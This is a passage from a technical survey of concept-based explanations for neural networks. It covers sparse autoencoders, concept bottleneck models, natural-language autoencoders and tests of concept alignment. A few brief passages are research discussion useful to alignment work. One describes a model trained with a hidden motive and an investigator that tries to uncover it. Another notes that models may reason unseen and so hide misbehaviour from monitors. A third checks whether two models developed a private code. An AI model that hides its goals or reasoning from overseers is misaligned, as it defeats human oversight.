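The last term makes the encoder one half of an autoencoder. The other half, the decoder, is trained to reproduce the picture from the k scores alone. A sparsity constraint keeps most scores near zero for any one picture.

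This objective doesn't refer to any idea that a person would recognise, so someone has to interpret each concept afterwards by looking at its highest-scoring pictures. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also suggest generating an artificial picture that maximises one concept's score minus the scores of all the others, but leave this for later work.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report a model that reached 99.03% accuracy on MNIST with only a handful of concepts. The images that scored highest for one concept showed diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and this concept strongly supported the predicted label for both of their example digits. The highest-scoring images for another concept were mostly stylised 2s. That concept supported the label of one example digit and counted against the label of the other.

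Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.56%, which the paper describes as on par with models of that size. These concepts were mostly conspicuous colours and simple patterns, and the pictures for one had stripes and vertical lines.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted units like the diagonal stroke, a recognisable part that several digits can share. The stylised 2 explains less, since saying that a picture resembles a stylised 2 nearly repeats the label. The colours are easy to recognise and helped diagnose at least one mistake. The model had labelled a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". However, few people would describe a deer by its background colour.

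The reconstruction error probably encourages concepts that cover large areas of the picture. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the sky might cover 600 of the 1,024 pixels and a deer's antlers 20. A decoder that gets the sky's colour wrong makes a much larger error than one that omits the antlers, although the antlers are better evidence for the label.

The names also rest on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own reading of the pictures, since they did not ask anyone else to identify the concepts.

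### Discovery inside a trained network

Researchers can also leave a trained network unchanged and look for concepts in its activations. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe many such methods as an encoder and a decoder inserted into the middle of the network. The early layers turn a picture into activations a. The encoder E turns these into k concept representations, and the decoder D turns the representations back into approximate activations:

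â = D(E(a))

The remaining layers can then compute a class score from â as they would from a. The explanation describes this score, which may differ from the score computed from a, although accurate reconstruction limits the difference.

The decoder now rebuilds activations instead of pixels. This should reduce the bias towards large areas of sky, because training has already shaped the activations to distinguish the labels.

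ICE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a good example because each step is simple arithmetic. It applies to classifiers with a common type of ending. A late layer produces a grid of cells, each a list of d numbers that are never negative. The network averages the lists over the grid, and a final linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Kůr and colleagues set out the method in a form that works like this for the label "zebra":

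1. An analyst runs n zebra pictures through the network as far as the last grid. If a grid has S cells, this gives n × S lists of d numbers.
2. ICE stacks the lists as the rows of a table Z. A hundred pictures with a 7 × 7 grid give 4,900 rows.
3. The analyst chooses k. ICE then looks for a dictionary U of k directions, each a list of d numbers, and for coefficients H such that Z ≈ HᵀU. Every row of Z is then approximately a weighted sum of the same k directions. ICE minimises the squared differences and allows no negative numbers in U or H.
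4. For a new picture, ICE keeps U fixed and finds the coefficients that best rebuild each cell. This gives one map per concept, which shows where in the picture the concept is present.
5. The average of a concept's map is its score.
6. The concept's weight is its direction multiplied, entry by entry, by the final layer's weights for "zebra", with the products added up. The score times the weight is the concept's contribution to the zebra score.

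Step 3 uses nonnegative matrix factorisation. Because none of the values in its matrices can be negative, one direction can never cancel another, and we can read each coefficient as an amount.

Suppose a grid has four cells with three numbers each, and the dictionary contains the directions A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 3).

| Cell | Activations | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
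| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the final layer's weights for "zebra" are (0.5, 1, −1). The weight of A is then 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the weight of B is 1 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −2. Concept A contributes 1 × 2 = 2 and concept B contributes 0.5 × (−2) = −1, for a total of 1. The original network gets the same score from the averaged activations, since 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 1 = 1. A constant may be added to both scores. The two scores match because A and B rebuild every cell exactly, which real dictionaries don't do.

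To name A, the analyst looks at the pictures with the highest average coefficients and at the regions where the coefficients are high. If these regions are striped, the analyst names A "stripes". The name isn't used in the calculations, so a wrong name wouldn't change any number in the explanation.

### Dictionaries larger than the layer

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary, but its dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons. Researchers want so many entries because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the theory that a network needing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron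 for several concepts. This causes little confusion as long as any one picture contains only a few of the concepts.

The encoder computes a list z of m scores from the activations a:

z = ReLU(Wₑᵀ(a − b) + c)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Wₑ, b and c are values learned in training. The decoder multiplies each score by its dictionary entry, adds up the results and adds b back to get â. Training minimises the average of

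‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second makes it costly to use many entries at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We could rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with scores that add up to 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a single score of 5. The second has the lower penalty, so the autoencoder tends to describe these activations with one entry, although neither neuron alone stands for the concept for that entry.

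De Santis and colleagues note that earlier researchers trained dictionaries up to 256 times the size of the layer, but kept their own to at most four times, because having a language model label pictures for every entry costs money. Some entries are never or very rarely active. De Santis and colleagues delete the entries that are active least often, stopping before the network's predictions from rebuilt activations become noticeably worse.

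### From a dictionary to a bottleneck model

Rao and colleagues (2024) built a concept bottleneck model, which De Santis and colleagues call DN-CBM, by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and using its scores directly as the concept layer. Because CLIP also gives words a direction, they could name each dictionary entry after the word whose direction was closest. This makes naming automatic, but it works only if the backbone is CLIP.

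De Santis and colleagues wanted a method for any image classifier. Their model, M-CBM, uses a dictionary in this way:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from the trained classifier's activations.
2. For each entry, GPT-4.1 receives ten pictures in which the entry is highly active, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten in which it is inactive. Half of the inactive ones closely resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name, which must not be the name of a class.
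3. A program merges entries whose names have almost the same meaning.
4. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 pictures per concept as showing it or not. It sees 25 pictures at a time, along with the concept's name and 25 reference pictures in which the entry is most active.
5. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels, and a linear classifier with few nonzero weights learns to predict the class from the concepts.

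De Santis and colleagues include steps 4 and 5 because they regard each name as a hypothesis about the dictionary entry. M-CBM therefore trains a new score to match each name. Rao and colleagues used the entries' own scores, but such a score keeps its original meaning even if the name is wrong.

The table compares accuracies when five concepts, on average, account for 95% of the contributions to a label. VLG-CBM gets its concepts from a language model and their labels from an object detector. De Santis and colleagues tested a version that labels concepts without using a picture's class.

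| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.12% | 64.55% | – |
| Label-free | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM (larger CLIP) | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

M-CBM was only three to seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and clearly more accurate than both models with concepts chosen in advance. DN-CBM's poor results show that discovering concepts first does not guarantee accuracy. Its dictionary came from CLIP, which had learned from general pictures and captions, whereas M-CBM's came from networks already trained on the bird, lesion or ImageNet pictures being classified. DN-CBM also lost more accuracy under the limit of five concepts. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30, it reached 69.98% on ImageNet, compared with 73.64% for M-CBM.

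The discovered concepts were also easier to predict. De Santis and colleagues measured how often a model scores a picture labelled as showing a concept higher than one labelled as not showing it. Guessing would give 50%. On the birds, M-CBM averaged 90.04% and VLG-CBM 62.03%, and on the skin lesions the figures were 80.57% and 73.37%. If the labels are accurate, this supports the view that concepts drawn from a network's own patterns are easier to learn than those suggested by a language model.

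GPT-4.1 labelled one model's concepts and an object detector labelled the other's. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may be worse at labelling, especially for medical images. A fairer test would have GPT-4.1 label both models' concepts.

Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or about $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. Most organisations can afford this, and it is much cheaper than asking doctors or birdwatchers to label the same pictures.

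### Different runs, split concepts and wrong names

If a dictionary describes what a network represents, training the autoencoder twice should produce roughly the same entries. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a layer's activations are always (2, 1) or (1, 2), a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs them exactly, and so does one containing (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first dictionary implies that both concepts are always present, while the second implies that only one is present at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the second, but in a layer with thousands of neurons, many dictionaries can do almost equally well.

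Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values, and found that only about 30% of the entries were shared. Autoencoders with the type of penalty shown above were more stable than a newer type, but they also varied.

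Another run could have produced a different explanation of the same network, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know *the* concepts behind a prediction. It matters less for a bottleneck model, which needs only one usable vocabulary. De Santis and colleagues report that M-CBM's accuracy on birds varied by just 0.13 percentage points over three runs, but all three used the same concept labels, so this figure doesn't show how much the vocabulary would change.

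Concepts can also split as the dictionary grows. An entry for "beak" in a small dictionary may become "hooked beak" and "long thin beak" in a larger one. Birdwatchers make the same distinction, so splitting isn't always a fault. But the dictionary's size then partly determines what counts as one concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first. The second autoencoder broke an entry for "Einstein" into entries such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A dictionary's entries are therefore not the smallest possible units, and no dictionary size is clearly the right one.

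M-CBM removes some duplicates by merging entries with similar names. But its program merges two names only if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.98, so it probably merges "red beak" with "beak that is red" but not "beak" with "hooked beak". A model that keeps both "beak" and "hooked beak" can split one contribution between them.

Names can be wrong even when the dictionary is good. Some of M-CBM's minor concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole slightly changed how the skin looked in the pictures, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change. Training a new concept layer doesn't fully solve the problem, because GPT-4.1 also labels the pictures. The new score may track skin tone quite well even if the original classifier responded to something else, in which case the name would be accurate for M-CBM but not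 for the original classifier.

One way to check a name is to use it to predict activations that nobody has seen yet. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this for neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Another model then used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and it was right 95% of the time. The test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random passages, so a description as vague as "American places" could be good enough for a neuron that responds to Colorado.

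A harder test required the judging model to predict the neuron's activation at each word. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then substituted the predicted activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Few automatic names for image concepts have been tested this rigorously.

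### Using the network's own neurons

Tigges and colleagues studied neurons because they doubt that interpretability needs a learned dictionary. Neurons are already part of the network, so if they are understandable, nobody has to choose a dictionary size or worry that a second run would give different entries.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the others, but some had several unrelated functions.

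A neuron that seems to have unrelated meanings may still have a consistent effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that activates for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the probability of the word "John", as in "John the Ripper" and the Gospel of John. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

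Cammarata also disputes the classic evidence for superposition. When researchers first studied the classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this mainly to flaws in the network's design. In a network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

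Cammarata presents the general theory as a working hypothesis, and what counts as "easy to interpret" is partly a matter of judgement. The results still weaken the argument that a sparse autoencoder is a necessary first step. But explaining one answer in terms of neurons may require a long list of them, since Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

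### Sentences in place of a dictionary

Neurons and dictionary entries both limit an explanation to a weighted list of fixed items. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by representing concepts as ordinary text. One language model, the encoder, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second language model, the decoder, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation.

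Both start as copies of the model under study and first practise on summaries of the text that produced the activations. The encoder then learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better rebuilding receive a higher reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as

1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is 0 for always predicting the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The practice stage typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

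The two models could have developed a private code in which the order of the paragraphs carried the information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

The method can reveal patterns that nobody would have listed in advance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began, often before the question contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

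People can also edit a description, much as they correct a concept in a bottleneck model. Claude had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and edited related words to match. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the change was strong enough, Claude usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

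With this method, the equivalent of a wrong name is a false sentence in the description. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text cited a particular chronicle. General themes were more often correct than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a passage were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from a description generally harmed the rebuilding more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original passage. Claims about what the model was computing are much harder to verify.

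A text description of an activation also has no relevance scores, whereas with ICE we can say that a concept contributed 2 points to the zebra score. Text is therefore better suited to finding a hypothesis than to accounting for a prediction.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with text descriptions of the model's activations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The method takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long conversation.

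For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss misbehaviour. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic describes plain-language readings of a model's inner workings as a way to make unsafe behaviour easier to detect. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

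The two teams made these decisions to suit their needs. Someone who monitors a language model wants to notice unexpected behaviour, and a roughly correct sentence can be enough for that. A dermatologist who wants to know why a classifier called a lesion malignant needs a short list of properties and the weight of each. Unlike a paragraph of text, a dictionary or a bottleneck model can supply this.

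## Does a concept score measure what its name says?

A dermatologist who reads that "irregular border" contributed 1.8 to a diagnosis will assume that the score measures how irregular the border is. A score that tracks the property in its name has concept alignment. Papers on concept models usually report how often the final label is correct, but this doesn't show whether the concept scores are aligned.

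### Why accuracy cannot answer the question

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1 for some photograph. A bottleneck replaces them with two arbitrary mixtures:

- r₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ = 5
- r₂ = z₁ − z₂ = 2

We can recover the original activations exactly from the mixtures. The difference r₁ − r₂ equals 3z₂, so z₂ = 1 and z₁ = r₂ + z₂ = 3. If the network's score for some species was 2z₁ − z₂, its value here is 5. A classifier that receives only the mixtures can compute the same score as (r₁ + 5r₂)/3, and the two formulas agree for every photograph.

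If we name r₁ "yellow belly" and r₂ "striped chest", the explanation becomes that the yellow belly contributed 1.67 to the score and the striped chest 3.33. The same explanation could be given for a plain grey bird, because the names don't affect any prediction.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a layer's activations vary in only m independent directions and the network's last step is linear, then m random mixtures of those activations will almost certainly be enough to rebuild the activations, and therefore every prediction, exactly. There is evidence that activations in real networks vary in far fewer directions than there are neurons, so a modest number of meaningless "concepts" may preserve nearly all the information in the activations.

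They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They drew the weights of each mixture at random, froze them, and trained only a linear classifier on the mixtures. As they added mixtures, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random mixtures. Results on CIFAR-10 and the CUB bird dataset were similar.

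Named concepts can still be meaningful, but a model with good concepts and a model with none can be about equally accurate. Similarly, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of concepts learned from vision-language models was not strongly correlated with label accuracy across three datasets.

Comparing each concept score with a human label doesn't work well with CUB's usual species-wide labels, because a model that recognises the species can get them all right without using any information from the belly. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match what the annotator reported for the individual photograph in only about 82% of cases. A model that predicted only what was visible would therefore be about 82% accurate. The standard models they trained were about 95% accurate, which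 requires predicting what is typical of the species.

### Reading the scores by their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues needed images in which they knew every concept, so they used Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects such as a red striped square. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, and the task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes.

They trained concept layers in several ways and then classified the pictures twice from the same concept scores. One classifier learned its own weights from the scores. The other was an oracle rule, the best rule for getting from the true concepts to the class, applied as if each score measured the concept it is named after.

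If a model's "red" score responds to blue and its "blue" score to red, a classifier trained on these scores will learn that a high "red" score means a blue object, and it will be right every time. The oracle rule will call every blue object red. A large gap between their accuracies therefore shows that the scores contain useful information but don't measure the concepts they are named after.

The table also gives concept accuracy, which is how often the model was right about whether a concept was present in the task's pictures.

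| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Oracle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, dissimilar pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
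| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

DINOv3 is a large image network, used here much like CLIP, and Grounding DINO detects objects described in words. All eight models look equally good when judged only by the trained classifiers.

Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO's labels gave a much higher concept accuracy than those from CLIP or DINOv3, but the oracle rule did barely better with them than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time. One likely reason is that an object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture, and a model that never detects anything is right about all the absent ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the concepts at all. Concept accuracy was only 70% on pictures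 in which all objects shared the concept, but the oracle rule almost always worked on them, probably because the scores ranked pictures correctly and only the cutoff between "present" and "absent" was wrong.

The oracle rule is strict because shape, colour and texture must all be right. If each were right 81% of the time, independently, the class would be right only 53% of the time. The test pictures are also very unlike the photographs that CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to this difference, so its 4% score is weak evidence of how it would do on birds.

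They call the property they measured "faithfulness", but that word more often refers to whether relevance scores reflect what a prediction depends on. That is a separate question, because an explanation can be right that the score named "red" determined the prediction even though that score measures blue.

### Concepts learned from other pictures

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of poor alignment. One is shifted data, where the model learned a concept from pictures unlike those it later has to explain. "Striped" may look different in a collection of fabrics than on a bird's chest, so a boundary that separates the fabrics perfectly can be in the wrong place for birds. This would explain why the oracle rule reached only 21% on dissimilar pictures, even though the labels were correct.

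They adapt an existing upper limit on the error:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept pictures + d/2 + other terms

Here d measures how much the network's representations of the two collections differ. Training a classifier to tell the collections apart gives the estimate d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d is 1.8.

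In the second case, the formula gives a useless guarantee: the task error is at most about 90 percentage points higher. But d may still help someone choose between concept collections, because calculating it doesn't require any concept labels for the task. On Elements, the correlation between d and the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.85 when comparing CUB with Broden, a large collection of pictures with labelled concepts, but they compared only these two collections.

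Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, had already shown how much the choice of concept pictures matters for ordinary photographs. They explained a single trained network, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, using concept pictures from either ADE20k or Pascal, two parts of the Broden dataset. Because the network stayed the same, any difference between the explanations came from the concept pictures.

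They first fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts in each picture. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

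Some of this is unavoidable, since an explanation can only use concepts labelled in its collection. But dogs are labelled in both collections, and they appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect such differences in content cause the conflicting explanations.

They then used NetDissect, a method that names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. Of the 123 neurons they labelled with both collections, 60 got very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other neurons got different but related names, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

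Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned TCAV's concept vectors from each collection. The two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular (average cosine about 0.08), although each detected its concept fairly well within its own collection. The researchers take this as another sign that explanations depend on the concept pictures. It is weaker evidence than the conflicting names, because two very different vectors can measure the same property. In the Elements test, the model trained with 25% random label errors identified 98% of the concepts correctly, even though its vectors had an average cosine of only 0.02 with the true ones.

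Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible but hard to do, because very few large picture collections have concept labels.

### Labels that are consistently wrong

The other cause is systematic error in the labels. A label-free model avoids shifted data by having a vision-language model label the task's own pictures, but then it learns that model's mistakes, which matter only if they follow a pattern.

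In a hypothetical set of four pictures, a labeller labels a picture "boat" whenever it detects water. The network has an activation that is 1 for water and 0 otherwise.

| Picture | Water activation | True label for "boat" | Given label | Error | Error × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
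| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for the usual kind of concept layer, training on imperfect labels gives the same result as training on true ones if this sum averages to zero for every activation. Here the average isn't zero, so the layer learns to treat water as evidence for a boat.

Now suppose the labeller makes mistakes at random, so that it is as likely to miss the boat on the lake (an error of −1) as to wrongly report one on the empty lake (an error of +1). Over many pictures like these, the products for the water activation cancel, so water gets no undeserved credit.

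Random errors make the scores less distinct. If 25% of the labels are flipped, pictures with a boat have an average label of 0.75 and pictures without one have an average of 0.25. A model that learns these averages will be less certain, but it will still rank pictures with a boat above those without one. This fits the result on Elements, where the oracle rule reached 98% with random errors in the labels. With CLIP's labels it reached only 54%, although the model reproduced them slightly more accurately than the labels with random errors.

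Schmalwasser and colleagues detect systematic errors by calculating how strongly a labeller's mistakes correlate with the network's activations. On Elements, all three labellers' mistakes clearly correlated with the activations, while random mistakes did not. The average correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This would make Grounding DINO the best choice, but its labels led to by far the worst result under the oracle rule. The correlation can show that errors are systematic, but it seems a poor guide to how much harm they do.

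In the same calculation for the first 50 CUB attributes, the mistakes of all three labellers again correlated with the activations. This suggests the problem isn't limited to artificial shapes. CUB's own labels are noisy, though, so some of the labels counted as mistakes may be correct.

Adding a few expert labels may help. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model's measure of similarity to spread a small number of expert labels to other pictures. The system predicted concepts substantially more accurately than models trained only on the vision-language model's labels.

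### Concepts that are harder to detect than the label

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect the concepts from a network's activations and comparing how well they did with how well a network recognises the scenes.

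Normalised average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a concept above those without it, treating every concept as if it were as rare as a class. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

These figures make the detectors look worse than they are, because even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when a concept is rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of yellow bellies and raises a false alarm for 5% of other birds. If only one bird in 200 had a yellow belly, about 8% of its detections would be correct. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low figures, though, because the classes really are that rare and the network still recognises them much better than it does the concepts.

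Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined the five most important concepts in another method's (IBD's) explanations for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its concepts: "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%).

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. That may be too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. A network that often misses any one of the toilet, the shower and the bathtub will rarely miss all three. Poor detection is still a reason to doubt a concept score, though. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, its "toilet" score may partly measure how much the picture looks like a bathroom.

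### Birds with one feature changed

If a score for "yellow crown" measures the crown, it should rise when the crown turns yellow and the rest of the bird stays the same. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 38,400 realistic generated pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An automatic check and human reviewers removed pictures in which the change had failed.

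The table shows how often models and people detected the new feature, how often they correctly left out the old one, and how accurate the models were on the same features in ordinary CUB photographs.

| | New feature detected | Old feature left out | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck model, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
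| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | – |

A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, did best of all the concept models tested but still missed the new feature more than half the time. The independently trained model predicted the old feature in almost half the pictures. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, one model predicted exactly the concepts it had learned for ordinary blue jays. Training on labels for individual photographs didn't solve the problem. The best model trained that way detected 32.8% of the new features.

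This is strong evidence that these scores often measure the species. But the pictures are artificial, so part of the drop could come from how the generator draws birds. Testing the same models on generated birds with no feature changed would measure that part.

Saralajew and colleagues did the reverse with real photographs, blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, the average score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The model was using the blurred part to identify the bird, but its concept scores hardly depended on whether that part was visible.

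They also built a model in which each concept score comes from a single small patch, so they could see where the evidence was. When they trained it on the usual species-wide labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the belly or wing, because the head is a good clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. So the species-wide labels caused at least part of the problem, and restricting the model to small patches wasn't enough to fix it.

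### Showing what each concept means

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to make the meaning of a concept visible. Their model combines prototypes with a concept bottleneck:

1. A segmentation network cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair and lips in a portrait.
2. An encoder compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and gives each prototype a probability.
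3. A table lists the concepts that belong to each prototype. One row might show a picture of a hairstyle next to "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair".
4. Each part takes its concepts from the prototypes it resembles.
5. A classifier predicts the label from the concepts alone, which it receives as yes or no.

Suppose a part has a probability of 0.88 for prototype A and 0.12 for prototype B. If the table gives "red" a probability of 0.95 for A and 0.10 for B, the part's probability of being red is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.10, or about 0.85, so the model treats it as red.

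Anyone can check what "red" means in this model by looking at all the prototypes that have it. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training picture. It also recalculates each prototype's description from its picture, so the description can't contain anything the picture doesn't show.

This made little difference to accuracy. On CUB, the model identified 63.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On celebrity portraits, its task accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.0%, and its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3%.

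The most useful result is that a person can reduce the effect of systematic label errors by editing the model's table of prototypes, which an ordinary bottleneck model doesn't have. Colamonaco and colleagues used pictures of coloured handwritten digits and changed the labels of 30% of the 3s to 1 and 30% of the 4s to 8. Some prototypes then had the wrong digit in the table, an error a person can easily see. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their entries raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

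But the table shows only what the prototypes look like. The model still has to match new parts to the right prototypes, and Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a stomach. Checking the table also takes time, since there are 120 prototypes for the portraits and 350 for the birds. Colamonaco and colleagues didn't test whether other people could find the errors in it. They also treated each bird photograph as a single part, so a prototype labelled "yellow belly" shows an entire bird, and nobody can tell from it whether the model uses the belly.

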